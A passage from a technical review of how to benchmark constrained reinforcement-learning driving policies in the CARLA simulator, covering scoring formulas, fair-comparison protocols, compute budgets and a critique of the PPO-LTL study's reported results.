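Under the scoring formula, pushing through an obstacle can raise or lower a driver's score. Suppose the obstacle is 39% of the way along the route. A driver that stops there without an infraction scores 39. A driver that pushes through and finishes the route scores about 59 or 60 if it collides with one vehicle. With two vehicle collisions, it scores 36 under the old formula and 42 under the new one. Pushing through therefore raises the score if the obstacle is in the first half of the route and the driver hits only one car, but a second collision can cancel the gain.

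Ranking constrained policies by driving score alone can be seriously misleading. A policy that has learned to respect a strict collision limit should stop at a closed corridor, and its driving score would then be lower than SimLingo's. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the constraint had made the driver worse.

Bulat and colleagues averaged driving score and decision accuracy over the corridor and two families in which the driver turns left across oncoming traffic. BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score of the nine entries, 71.8, but the lowest decision accuracy, 0.26. TF++ had the lowest driving score, 59.5, and a decision accuracy of 0.49. The top three entries were the same on both measures. TFv6 stopped in every corridor blocked by parked cars but waited in only 6 of the 29 cases where the gap in moving traffic was too short to use.

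Decision accuracy depends on where the experimenters draw the line between passable and blocked. A corridor 2.07 metres wide counts as blocked even though the car fits, and one version of PlanT 2.0 drove through it three times without contact. When Bulat and colleagues relabelled that width and varied the safety margin for gaps in traffic, the top two and bottom two drivers kept their places and only the middle of the ranking changed. None of the drivers they tested had been trained under a cost limit, so it is still unknown how constrained policies would behave in the corridor.

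### Why the driving score cannot show whether a policy met its limit

The cost limit applies to an average of summed violations. The driving score multiplies progress by a nonlinear function of violations, so readers cannot calculate that average from the score. In the hypothetical test below, three policies each drive ten routes. The cost is 1 per vehicle collision, the limit is 0.1 per route, and the score uses the version 2.1 formula.

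| Policy | Route completion | Cost per route | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 59% of every route, no collisions | 59% | 0 | 59 |
| Finishes every route with one collision | 100% | 1.0 | 59 |
| Finishes every route, all ten collisions on one of them | 100% | 1.0 | 91 |

The first two policies have the same driving score, although the first stays within its cost limit and the second exceeds it tenfold. The second and third policies have the same cost, but their scores differ by 32 points because each additional collision on a route lowers the score by less than the one before.

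Published results show the same ambiguity. When Jaeger and colleagues compared driving models on the original Longest6 in 2023, Interfuser and TransFuser both had a driving score of 47. Interfuser completed 74% of the distance with 1.14 vehicle collisions per kilometre, while TransFuser completed 93% with 2.45. Only Interfuser would have met a limit of two vehicle collisions per kilometre.

One might try to avoid the problem by using the Leaderboard's own coefficients as costs. Let $X = \sum_j c_j n_j$ be the undiscounted cost of a route, leaving off-road driving aside. Since $1/(1+X)$ is a convex function,

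$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+X}\right] \ge \frac{1}{1+\mathbb{E}[X]}$$

A policy that keeps its expected cost at or below 0.1 therefore has an average infraction penalty of at least 0.91. This links the training constraint to the test score, but a policy can score 0.91 without meeting the constraint. The third policy in the table has an average penalty of 0.91, and its expected cost with these coefficients is 0.7, seven times the limit.

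Cost alone is not enough either, since a parked car can meet almost any collision limit. Constrained-learning papers should therefore report the driving score and the measured cost beside its limit. This adds little extra reporting, since Delavari and colleagues list success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score among the most common measures in CARLA research. The Leaderboard's output lists the infractions on each route, so an experimenter can use it to count collisions per episode. This list is only partly sufficient, because the cost limit may cover events that the Leaderboard does not count, such as touching a lane marking.

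The same test drives can supply both the driving score and the training cost if the program logs that cost at every step. If training ended each episode at the first collision, the experimenter can calculate the cost up to that point and use the whole drive for the driving score. Counting cost after the collision could make a policy appear to break a limit that it met under its training rules.

### CaRL: reinforcement learning without a cost limit

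CaRL shows how far reinforcement learning can get on these routes without any cost limit. Jaeger and colleagues trained it with PPO on a simplified overhead map that the simulator draws from its ground truth. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = \text{RC}_t \prod p_t - T$$

where $\text{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in that step. Each factor $p_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the reward during minor violations such as speeding. A major infraction ends the episode. The final term $T$ is 1 for a collision or a red light and 0 otherwise.

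Earlier planners usually added up separate rewards for speed, position and orientation, and some policies learned to exploit them. Roach, the best-known of these planners in CARLA, was rewarded for standing still at a red light, and in some training runs it learned to wait through the green light to collect more reward. CaRL's reward can't be exploited this way, because a route contains only 100 points and the car has to move to earn them.

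The simple reward is harder to learn from and worked only with large mini-batches, the sets of driving steps used for each network update. With mini-batches of 256 steps, the simple reward produced a driving score of 21 on Longest6 v2, compared with 34 for Roach's reward. With 1,024 steps, the simple reward's score rose to 38 and Roach's fell to 2. Jaeger and colleagues then trained on 300 million steps instead of 10 million, which took a week on eight GPUs. The table gives the final results, with collisions presumably measured per kilometre, as in the Leaderboard's overall results.

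| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completion | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| PlanT | Imitation | 62 | 96% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% | 0.45 | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% | 0.97 | 2.55 |

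CaRL had a far larger training budget than Roach and Think2Drive, which Jaeger and colleagues reimplemented with the settings from the original papers, so part of its lead may come from scale. In the mini-batch experiment, the simple reward led Roach's by only 4 points when each used its better mini-batch size. PlanT 2.0 has since reached a higher driving score than CaRL on the same benchmark, 74.7, but its pedestrian collision rate was 0.03, three times CaRL's.

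CaRL's reward discourages collisions, but less strongly as the car nears the end of the route. Before discounting, a collision after 20% of the route loses up to 80 points of future reward and adds a final penalty of 1. After 95%, a collision loses at most 5 points and adds the same penalty. As with any penalty, the reward does not specify an acceptable collision rate.

At 0.36 vehicle collisions per kilometre, CaRL has roughly 0.44 collisions per route on routes of about 1.5 km with 82% completion. Some of these are not the policy's fault, since CARLA also counts collisions in which another car runs a red light and hits CaRL from behind. Even if half were of this kind, the remaining collisions would be about twice a limit of 0.1 per route.

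## Setting up a fair comparison

A change unrelated to safety can affect a driving score as much as a new method can. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach with different PPO settings and the same reward, its driving score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22 to 33. If a constrained method had received the better settings and its baseline had kept the old ones, readers would have credited the gain to the cost limit. A protocol guards against this by holding everything constant except how each method handles cost, and by setting the rules for choosing a winner before there are any results.

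### Fixing the driving task

The experimenter should pick a CARLA version that works with every method's code and use it for the whole experiment. Version 0.9.15 is a reasonable choice despite its collision-sensor fault, because CaRL and Longest6 v2 use it. Since version 0.9.14, CARLA has been able to run without a graphics card when the policy needs no camera, which saves a lot of GPU memory.

Small towns take less compute to simulate, so Jaeger and colleagues trained only in Towns 1 to 7 and 10. Traffic density should be given per kilometre of road, since 50 cars amount to 17 per kilometre in Town 1 but 36 in Town 2. Weather matters mostly for policies that use cameras, so one fixed weather preset is enough for a policy that reads positions from the simulator.

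An overhead map drawn from the simulator's ground truth takes the least computation of the possible observations, and it separates how a method handles constraints from how well it perceives the scene. Cameras are closer to what a real car uses but add perception errors as a second source of failure. The map's range matters too. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, so a policy whose map shows only 30 metres ahead will hit some obstacles however it was trained. Roach's map had that 30-metre range. When Jaeger and colleagues extended it to 78 metres and showed the planned route only at intersections, the rate of vehicle collisions fell from 1.41 to 0.91, but the driving score also fell, from 41 to 31, because the car missed more turns.

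Continuous steering with a single axis for throttle and brake suits most of the methods. If one method needs discrete actions, as a mask usually does, all the methods should use them. The number of decisions per second should stay the same between training and testing. Jaeger and colleagues ran the simulator at 10 steps per second in training and 20 in testing, but held each action for two steps in testing, so the policy made 10 decisions per second in both. A cost that counts every frame of contact would still double at test time unless the program corrects for the frame rate.

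A trained policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, and testers often use the distribution's mean or most likely value instead of sampling from it. The cost limit in training applied to sampled actions, so the tested policy is slightly different and may have a different cost. A fair comparison uses the same rule for all methods. With Roach, using the mean instead of the most likely value raised the driving score by only one point but reduced the standard deviation across training seeds from 10 to 7.

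All methods should also share one reward. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a study of driving in a town absent from training, does this by defining the reward in the CARLA environment. However, that reward subtracts 500 for a collision. In a constrained comparison where collisions also have their own cost, the learner would be penalized twice for the same violation, and the reward would partly measure collision avoidance. The shared reward should therefore exclude any violation that has its own cost. The fixed-penalty baseline then adds the penalty back with a stated weight.

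### Separating training, tuning and test routes

The experimenter trains the policy on training routes, chooses settings and saved policies on tuning routes, and uses test routes only for the final result. Choosing on the test routes would favor settings that happened to do well there by chance, making the final result look better than it should. For example, if 20 settings all produce drivers that crash in 10% of drives, and the experimenter tests each one on 50 drives, the lowest measured collision rate will be about 3% on average.

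Klingner, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, reserved Town 5 for testing an imitation-learning driver and tuned it on routes in towns it had already seen in training. Jaeger and colleagues (2023) instead used 16 development routes in Towns 2 and 5, which they had withheld from training. Tuning in an unfamiliar town favours settings that generalise, but the final test must then use another town. One workable split is to train in Towns 1, 3, 4 and 6, tune in Town 2 and test in Town 5.

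This split does not suit Longest6 v2, which tests in all six of the first towns. To get scores comparable with other results on that benchmark, an experimenter can train in all six and make no claim about unfamiliar towns. In either case, the paper should report cost on both the training and test routes, because the algorithm enforced its limit only on the training routes. A policy that meets the limit in training but exceeds it in Town 5 has a generalisation problem, which a better multiplier may not solve.

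Route length and content also affect the measured cost. Klingner and colleagues excluded routes longer than a kilometre from their training data because such routes mostly involve following a lane. A test set of long routes could similarly hide a policy's lane departures on bends. CARLA supplies few ready-made traffic situations, so Jaeger and colleagues wrote a script that generates random one-kilometre routes, tries to place a situation about every 100 metres, and discards those that fail to load. Every method in a comparison should train on the same generated files.

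### Giving every method the same resources

Tomilin and colleagues trained their PPO-based methods with the same policy network and learning rate, for 500 million environment steps each. Methods that estimate future cost also had a second critic, the same size as the first. This is a good pattern to follow. Some additions, such as Sauté's remaining budget or the cost model in a safety layer, are part of the method, and a paper comparing methods should list them.

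The interaction budget should count every step in the simulator. If a safety layer needs one million steps of warm-up driving, a ten-million-step budget leaves nine million for the rest. Steps used to train a safe starting policy for C-TRPO count too. Counting steps is fairer than counting hours, since hours also depend on how well the code is optimised. But a method that takes twice as long per step is less useful, so the paper should also report hours.

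Tuning budgets are harder to equalise. Jaeger and colleagues note that slow simulators make automatic tuning impractical, and they took their PPO settings from work on Atari games. It is sensible to borrow settings that all methods share, but the settings that control cost still need a search. The simplest rule is to give each method the same number of trials, with the same number of steps and seeds per trial. A PID controller's three constants then get a sparser search than a multiplier's single step size, which is fair because a practitioner would face the same difficulty. The fixed-penalty baseline should get as many trials to tune its weight as any constrained method gets.

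The search should vary settings together. Roach's driving score fell from 22 to 2 when Jaeger and colleagues changed only its learning rate and learning-rate schedule to the Atari values. Adopting all the Atari settings raised the score to 33. Testing one setting at a time would have ruled out that learning rate. The shared settings should be chosen as carefully as the cost settings, because Tomilin and colleagues found that a single PPO setting could reverse a ranking.

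Tuning runs should be full length. Runs a fifth as long save compute, but for Lagrangian methods they favour large step sizes, because a slowly growing multiplier has no time to take effect. A paper that tunes on shorter runs should at least show that the chosen setting still works in a full run.

### Fixing the limit and the checkpoint rule

Before training any constrained method, the experimenter should write down the cost limits, chosen from the reference policies as described earlier, and the rule for deciding which checkpoint (saved policy) to report. The rule matters because cost can swing during training. The *Case Study* from OmniSafe, a library of constrained algorithms, shows large swings for PPO-Lagrangian in particular. If a run's cost moves between 0.04 and 0.16 around a limit of 0.10, anyone who looks at the test results first can find a checkpoint within the limit to report.

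Reporting the last checkpoint is simple and takes no extra work, but if a method's cost swings above and below the limit, whether it passes depends on when training happened to stop. The alternative is to test several checkpoints, such as the last five, on the tuning routes and keep the one with the highest reward among those within the limit, or the one with the lowest cost if none qualifies. This is closer to what an engineer would do before deploying a policy. It also favors unstable methods by giving them five chances to meet the limit, so the paper should report the last checkpoint as well.

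### Ranking on reward and cost

Papers often combine reward and cost into one number by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward. This is a poor way to rank policies, as the following invented results show. The reward is the percentage of the route completed, the cost is the number of collisions per route, and the cost limit is 0.10.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Total, weight 50 | Total, weight 200 | Total, weight 500 | Total, weight 5,000 |
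|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90 | 0.30 | **75** | 30 | −60 | −1,410 |
| Steady | 75 | 0.08 | 71 | **59** | 35 | −325 |
| Cautious | 60 | 0.02 | 59 | 56 | **50** | −40 |
| Barely moves | 2 | 0.00 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

Each policy wins under one of the weights, so the result depends on which weight the experimenter chooses. The constrained problem already contains a ranking rule that avoids this. The experimenter first removes the policies that exceed the limit and then compares the rest by reward. This rule excludes Fast, and Steady wins with a reward of 75. The experimenter can list the excluded policies separately, ordered by how far they exceed the limit.

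A car that barely moves also passes the feasibility test and can be identified only by its reward. Jaeger and colleagues found that, with large mini-batches and Roach's reward, their policy got stuck standing still on many routes because a stationary car still earned the rewards for position and orientation. If every other policy exceeds the limit, a stationary car ranks first, so it helps to set a minimum route completion in advance, such as 50%.

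A strict threshold can give too much weight to tiny differences. Tomilin and colleagues award a win to the method with the highest reward among those whose cost is below 25. On the easiest version of one navigation task, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, while PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. PPO-Lagrangian wins because its cost is 0.2 lower, a difference that measurement error could easily reverse. A third category for policies too close to the limit to classify reliably would be more accurate.

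Averaging over training seeds can hide failures too. Suppose four seeds produce policies with a cost of 0.02 and a fifth produces one with a cost of 0.40. The average is 0.096, just within the limit of 0.10, even though the fifth policy's cost is four times the limit. Anyone who uses the method will end up with a single policy, so the paper should also report the share of seeds that meet the limit.

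With enough compute, the experimenter can train each method at several limits and plot the measured reward against the measured cost. Plotting reward against the requested limit instead would hide when a method stays far below its limit or regularly exceeds it. In the invented example that follows, each method's measured cost exactly equals the limit at every setting.

| Cost limit | Reward, method A | Reward, method B |
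|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 62 |
| 0.10 | 75 | 70 |
| 0.20 | 85 | 74 |

Method A is better at limits of 0.10 and 0.20, and method B is better at 0.05. Testing only one of these limits would have made one method look better overall. The fixed-penalty baseline belongs on the same plot, with one point for each penalty weight.

Tomilin and colleagues ran such a test for PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. If driving in CARLA behaves the same way, most of the differences between methods may appear at strict limits, where they are also hardest to measure.

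### Violations during training

A policy can end training within its cost limit after thousands of crashes along the way. Tomilin and colleagues compared four constrained methods on a task in which a simulated humanoid had to respect a speed limit. All four met the limit at the end, but three had exceeded it during training. In a simulator, crashes during training harm nobody, so the final policy's cost should normally decide the ranking. Violations during training matter when a method is meant for learning on a real vehicle, or when safe exploration is its main claimed advantage.

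They define cumulative violation as the average excess of cost over the limit during training, divided by the limit. For $N$ equally spaced measurements $C_1, \dots, C_N$ and a limit $d$, it is approximately

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\max(C_k - d,\; 0)$$

Suppose the limit is 0.10 and five measurements give costs of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.08. The excesses are 0.30, 0.20, 0.05, 0 and 0, which average 0.11. Dividing by 0.10 gives a cumulative violation of 1.1, meaning the average excess is 110% of the limit. The last two measurements count as zero, so they do not offset the earlier excesses. This method's final policy is within the limit, but its cumulative violation is higher than the 0.2 of a second method with a constant cost of 0.12, whose final policy is infeasible.

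The measure can make slow learning look like safe learning unless the reward curve is shown with it, because a policy that takes a long time to start moving has few early collisions. It also divides by the limit, so it becomes very large when the limit is close to zero. The measurements should come from the training drives, because test drives usually leave out the random exploration that caused some of the crashes.

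OmniSafe reports two other useful measures from the training record, the largest violation and how often the cost stays below the limit. However, its plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which in a safety study may be the worst failures. A CARLA comparison should keep those points.

### What the runs cost

Jaeger and colleagues published some of the most useful measurements of CARLA training speed. They optimised the Leaderboard code for training, used an overhead map instead of cameras and ran several simulators in parallel.

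| Training set-up | Steps | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach with its original PPO settings | 10 million | One A100 GPU | 32 hours |
| Roach with Atari settings | 10 million | One A100 GPU | 22 hours |
| CaRL at full scale | 300 million | Eight A100 GPUs | One week |

The second row works out at roughly 130 steps per second. Much of that speed came from engineering. Resetting the standard Leaderboard environment can take up to a minute, and tying each simulator to one town and calculating all routes beforehand avoided that delay. The paper also recommends 12 to 24 processor cores per GPU, because the simulation runs mostly on the processor.

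The table below shows how long the final training runs for five methods would take at 22 hours per run, except in the last column, which uses CaRL's full-scale budget.

| Seeds per method | Runs | 10 million steps, one GPU | 300 million steps, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 14 days | 15 weeks |
| 10 | 50 | 46 days | 50 weeks |
| 20 | 100 | 92 days | 100 weeks |

These estimates use PPO's speed for the constrained methods, although an extra critic would slow them down somewhat. They also exclude tuning. Ten trials per method with one seed each would add 46 days on one GPU, and testing three cost limits would triple the number of final runs.

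Evaluation time is easy to overlook. At CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h, the 36 routes of Longest6 v2 take about 3.3 simulated hours. If CARLA runs in real time, evaluating 50 policies three times each takes nearly 500 hours, almost half as long as training them for 10 million steps. The evaluations can run in parallel on several simulators, but the faster training code cannot replace the official evaluation code.

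Camera policies need more hardware. *CLEAR* (2026) reports about 6 GB of GPU memory per CARLA server, and had to move the simulators to separate machines to run 64 in parallel. Adding servers to one GPU has diminishing returns. In *CosFly* (2026), which used CARLA to record images for a dataset, going from one server to six raised the speed only from 1.07 to 2.68 frames per second. Recording a dataset is a different workload from training, so these figures show the limits of rendering better than they predict training speed.

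Software crashes in the simulator roughly doubled the training time of Jaeger and colleagues' large runs, which used more than 100 servers. These crashes can also bias results. If the simulator fails more often in dense traffic, dropping the interrupted test drives removes some of the hardest ones. The experimenter should decide beforehand to repeat every interrupted drive and should report any that never finished.

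### Screening in a faster simulator

If 50 CARLA runs are not feasible, researchers can first use a faster simulator to rule out some methods. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports 100 million steps in about 30 hours on four L4 GPUs in nuPlan, a lightweight simulator based on recorded traffic. At that rate, 50 runs of 10 million steps would take about six days, although the team first had to build a much faster version of the simulator. *Pictura* (2026) reports two billion steps in three hours in another driving simulator, but it counts each agent's steps separately, so its total is not comparable with a count for one car. Constrained algorithms can also be tested without any driving. Tomilin and colleagues completed a 500-million-step PPO run on a simple robot arm in 13 minutes.

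A method's ranking in screening may not transfer to CARLA, and there is some evidence for this objection. Jaeger and colleagues designed a version of CaRL's reward for nuPlan, which, together with twice as many training steps, raised the nuPlan score by about 2.5 points. In preliminary experiments, the same reward made driving in CARLA worse. A car in nuPlan starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, so the policy cannot avoid driving. In CARLA, the policy could collect the rewards for comfort and safe distance by standing still. This difference especially affects constrained methods, because standing still also satisfies most cost limits.

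Rankings can change even within CARLA. CaRL scored far above Roach on Longest6 v2, but in *PlanRL* (2026) a version of CaRL scored below Roach on a benchmark in Town 2. In the widest gap, CaRL scored 15 and Roach scored 65. The two benchmarks use different routes and traffic, and the teams may also have run CaRL differently, so the reversal could have more than one cause.

Screening is therefore safest for finding broken code and ruling out settings that fail everywhere. Using it to drop a whole method is riskier. One partial check is to train three methods, including one that did badly in the fast simulator, with a few seeds in both simulators and see whether they rank in the same order. All policies in the final results should have been trained in CARLA.

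### Reporting checklist

A paper that includes the following lets another team repeat the comparison or dispute it:

- CARLA version, simulation and decision rates, towns, weather, and cars and pedestrians per kilometre of road.
- Contents and range of the observation, the action space, and the rule for choosing actions in testing.
- Formulas for the reward and each cost, the discount, and the events that end an episode.
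- Files for the training, tuning and test routes.
- Network sizes, total steps per run including warm-up, and any extra inputs or models.
- Search ranges, number of tuning trials and final settings for every method, including the fixed penalty.
- Cost limits, minimum route completion and checkpoint rule, with the date on which the team fixed them.
- Number of training seeds per method and evaluation runs per policy.
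- Reward, cost, route completion and collisions per kilometre for each seed, and the share of seeds within the limit.
- A plot of measured reward against measured cost, or a statement that the team tested only one limit.
- Cumulative violation, highest cost and total collisions during training, with no outliers removed.
- Failed training runs, interrupted test drives and what the team did about them.
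- Hardware and hours for tuning, training and testing.

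## What published comparisons did and found

Only one of the five recent comparisons in the table below trained its drivers in CARLA. That study, *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested PPO-LTL, which turns traffic rules written in a formal logic into costs. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and a later study by Li and colleagues used Highway-Env, a much simpler driving simulator. Both built their methods on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored data from past driving. Gao and colleagues ran the lane-keeping experiment in Duckietown described earlier. CRAX, the robot benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, has no driving tasks, but it trains each method far more than the CARLA study did.

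| Study | Simulator and task | Compared with | Cost and limit | Training per method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | **CARLA 0.9.13**, Town 2 | PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, mask, shield, two others | Weighted rule violations; 0.02 or 0.1 | 100,000 steps, 3 seeds | Collision rate 0.143, against 0.262 for PPO |
| Leng and colleagues | Highway-Env, intersection | PPO and SAC with near-miss penalties, SAC-Lagrangian, CPO | Predicted collisions; 0.05 | 10,000 episodes, 5 seeds | Collisions in 1.6% of drives, against 12.6% for the best baseline |
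| Li and colleagues | Highway-Env, intersection | SAC, a Lagrangian method, five others | Distance to vehicles and road edges, enforced at every step | 3 runs | Violations in 4.5% of drives, against 11.5% for the best baseline |
| Gao and colleagues | Duckietown, lane-keeping | PPO with fixed weights | Lane deviation, 5 cm; collisions, 0.02 per episode | 2 seeds | Deviation of 3.1 cm, against 10.4 cm |
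| Tomilin and colleagues | CRAX, eight robot tasks | PPO and seven methods that use cost | Varies by task; 25 per episode | 500 million steps, 10 seeds | No method best across tasks |

### How PPO-LTL turns traffic rules into costs

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds rules from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the car is in a collision", and from operators that refer to time. $G$ means "always" and $F$ means "eventually". The rule

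$$G\,\neg\text{collision} \;\land\; F\,\text{destination}$$

requires a drive that never includes a collision and reaches the destination at some point.

PPO-LTL compiles each rule into an automaton, a machine that changes state as events happen. For a rule about stopping before a junction, the state would record whether the car has stopped yet. Each violation adds a cost weighted by the rule's importance, and PPO-LTL sums the costs across all the rules. A car cannot break an "eventually" rule at any particular step, since it might still meet the condition later, so PPO-LTL keeps adding a cost until it does. The policy's observation includes the automaton's state because otherwise two moments with different costs could produce identical observations.

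Writing the rules takes care. Zhang and colleagues give this example for junctions:

$$G(\text{intersection} \to F\,\text{green})$$

A car that runs a red light still satisfies this rule if the light later turns green, and traffic lights nearly always do. The rule $G(\text{enter} \to \text{green})$ would forbid running the light by requiring it to be green when the car enters.

The junction rule is only an illustration. The safety measures in the CARLA experiment cover collisions, leaving the track, lane invasions, heading, weaving, speeding and jerky steering, but not red lights. An ordinary cost function could penalize most of these at the step where they happen, without an automaton. Few of the experiment's rules depend on the order of events, so it is a weak test of whether temporal logic helps.

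The rest of the algorithm is PPO-Lagrangian with a separate multiplier for each rule. Zhang and colleagues prove that training approaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer improve the objective. Their bound includes terms that don't shrink with longer training, and it doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets its cost limit.

### The CARLA experiment

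Zhang and colleagues trained every method for 100,000 steps with three seeds. The policies took as input measurements of the car and a semantic segmentation image, which labels each pixel by the type of object it shows. The cost limit was 0.02 for PPO-LTL-A and a looser 0.1 for PPO-LTL-B.

The six baselines were PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Mask, PPO-Shielding, TIRL-PPO and TIRL-SAC. PPO-Mask replaces imminent unsafe actions with a fixed fallback such as hard braking. TIRL-PPO and TIRL-SAC are described only as "standard Safe RL baselines", with no explanation of how they work. The table gives averages over the seeds. The column "collisions ÷ length" is calculated from the two columns before it and does not appear in the paper.

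| Method | Collision rate | Route completion | Length (steps) | Collisions | Collisions ÷ length | Cost | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 | 0.013 | 4,030 | 8.0 | 0.002 | – | – |
| TIRL-PPO | 0.173 | 0.083 | 9,460 | 7.3 | 0.001 | – | – |
| TIRL-SAC | 0.336 | 0.027 | 926 | 57.3 | 0.062 | – | – |
| PPO-Mask | 0.408 | 0.010 | 1,338 | 38.0 | 0.028 | – | – |
| PPO-Shielding | 0.267 | 0.072 | 93 | 164.3 | 1.767 | – | – |
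| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 | 0.077 | 6,616 | 103.0 | 0.016 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| PPO-LTL-A | **0.143** | 0.077 | 703 | 154.3 | 0.219 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| PPO-LTL-B | 0.170 | **0.236** | 4,859 | 10.0 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Zhang and colleagues consider these results a clear success. PPO-LTL-A has the lowest collision rate, 45% below PPO's, and PPO-LTL-B completes nearly three times as much of the route as the best baseline. They say the baselines fail in different ways: TIRL-PPO hardly moves, PPO-Shielding drives recklessly, PPO-Mask gets stuck after sudden stops, and PPO-Lagrangian makes little progress because it lacks foresight. They also report that monitoring the rules added less than 1% to training time.

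However, none of these policies can drive. PPO-LTL-B covers less than a quarter of the route, and PPO covers about 1%. They trained for a hundredth as many steps as the 2017 CARLA agent, which also drove badly. The comparison therefore describes how the methods behave early in learning, which may not predict how they behave once the car can follow a road. A run took about 43 minutes, so a million steps would have taken about seven hours.

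The paper names only Town 2, so the results cannot show how the policies drive in an unfamiliar town. It also uses CARLA 0.9.13, one of the releases in which the collision sensor can mishandle pedestrians and bicycles.

### A collision rate that does not match the collision count

Zhang and colleagues define the violation rate as the number of violation events divided by the total number of steps. By this definition, PPO's 8.0 collisions in 4,030 steps would give a rate of 0.002, but the reported rate is 0.262, about 130 times higher. The same calculation would give PPO-Shielding more than one collision per step. For PPO-LTL-A, the calculated rate is 0.219 and the reported rate is 0.143.

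The methods rank differently under the two rates. PPO-LTL-A is the safest by the reported rate but the second most dangerous by the calculated one, and plain PPO moves from fifth place to second.

An average of three ratios can differ from the ratio of two averages, but this can't explain the difference for PPO if the columns describe the same three runs. An average of 8.0 collisions means 24 across the three runs, and the longest run must have at least 4,030 steps, so its collision rate is at most 0.006. The other two runs would need an average rate of about 0.39 to bring the overall average to 0.262. The standard deviation would then be at least 0.18, but the reported value is 0.115.

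The counts and rates might instead cover different periods, or the rates might be averages over separate test drives. The paper does not define the columns well enough to tell, so it would be safer to check the evaluation code or the raw logs before using these numbers.

The mismatch also weakens the explanation of the results. Zhang and colleagues call PPO-Shielding reckless because it had 164.3 collisions in 93 steps. PPO-LTL-A had nearly as many collisions, 154.3, and its drive was also short, at 703 steps, so if these figures are good evidence against the shield, they are also evidence against PPO-LTL-A.

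### Whether the cost limit made the difference

PPO-LTL-A is infeasible because its reported cost of 0.25 is more than twelve times its limit of 0.02, while PPO-LTL-B is within its limit. The unit of these costs is unclear, because cost is an average per step in the formal problem but an average per episode in the evaluation. Over a drive of 703 steps, a limit of 0.02 per step would allow a total cost of about 14, which is about 700 times what a limit of 0.02 per episode would allow.

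The small final multipliers are a bigger reason for doubt. With a multiplier of 0.03, the penalty outweighs the reward only when an action's cost advantage is more than 33 times its reward advantage. PPO-LTL-B's multiplier rounds to zero, so by the end of training its objective was practically the same as PPO's. The earlier example of a slow multiplier used the same cost and limit as PPO-LTL-A, and its multiplier had reached only 0.115 after 50 updates, the number in a run of 100,000 steps at 2,000 steps per update.

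PPO-Lagrangian has a reported cost of 0.00 but a collision rate of 0.233, so its cost cannot have included collisions on any ordinary scale. The paper does not give this baseline's cost function or limit. In ZonesEnv, a task in which a simulated robot has to visit coloured zones in the right order, PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier also ended at zero, although Zhang and colleagues report a violation cost of 56.98. The multiplier apparently depended on something other than the rule violations, in which case the baseline had no chance to learn the rules.

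Zhang and colleagues also tested other settings of PPO-LTL in CARLA, including three more cost limits.

| Cost limit | Collision rate | Measured cost | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.229 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 (PPO-LTL-A) | 0.143 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.273 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 (PPO-LTL-B) | 0.170 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The loosest limit has the lowest cost and the highest collision rate. If the limit controlled the policy, a looser limit should lead to a higher cost. Other settings may differ between the rows, so the table does not isolate the limit's effect, but it contains no evidence that the limit worked as intended.

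The most informative run used a multiplier step size of 0.00001, at which 50 updates with PPO-LTL-A's cost and limit would raise the multiplier by only about 0.0001. The constraint could hardly have influenced this policy, yet its collision rate was 0.160, close to PPO-LTL-A's 0.143 and far below PPO's 0.262. Either the rates vary widely by chance, or something in the PPO-LTL set-up other than the constraint lowers them. Removing the collision rule also had little effect, giving a collision rate of 0.159.

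A version that penalized only collisions, with no temporal logic, completed 26.9% of the route on average, more than PPO-LTL-B. The standard deviation, 29.7 percentage points, was larger than the mean. For example, one run covering about 60% of the route and two covering about 10% each would produce these figures.

The paper reports 20 PPO-LTL settings besides PPO-LTL-A and PPO-LTL-B. Their median collision rate is 0.24, about the same as PPO-Lagrangian's. Eighteen of the 20 completed more of the route than PPO, which is some evidence that PPO-LTL gets the car moving, but their median completion of 4% was below PPO-Lagrangian's 7.7%. The paper doesn't report how PPO-LTL-A and PPO-LTL-B were chosen or how much tuning the baselines received. With so many PPO-LTL settings, the best could look good by luck, and having only three seeds per method makes that difficult to rule out.

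The pattern from CARLA did not hold in ZonesEnv, where plain PPO hit walls least often, at 3.7%, compared with 4.3% and 4.7% for the two PPO-LTL versions. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest reward, 23.2, against about 18 for PPO and PPO-LTL. Zhang and colleagues call that reward deceptive because PPO-Lagrangian's violation cost was 56.98, but they list no violation cost for the other methods, so readers cannot check how well PPO-LTL followed the rules.

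### Two studies of intersections in Highway-Env

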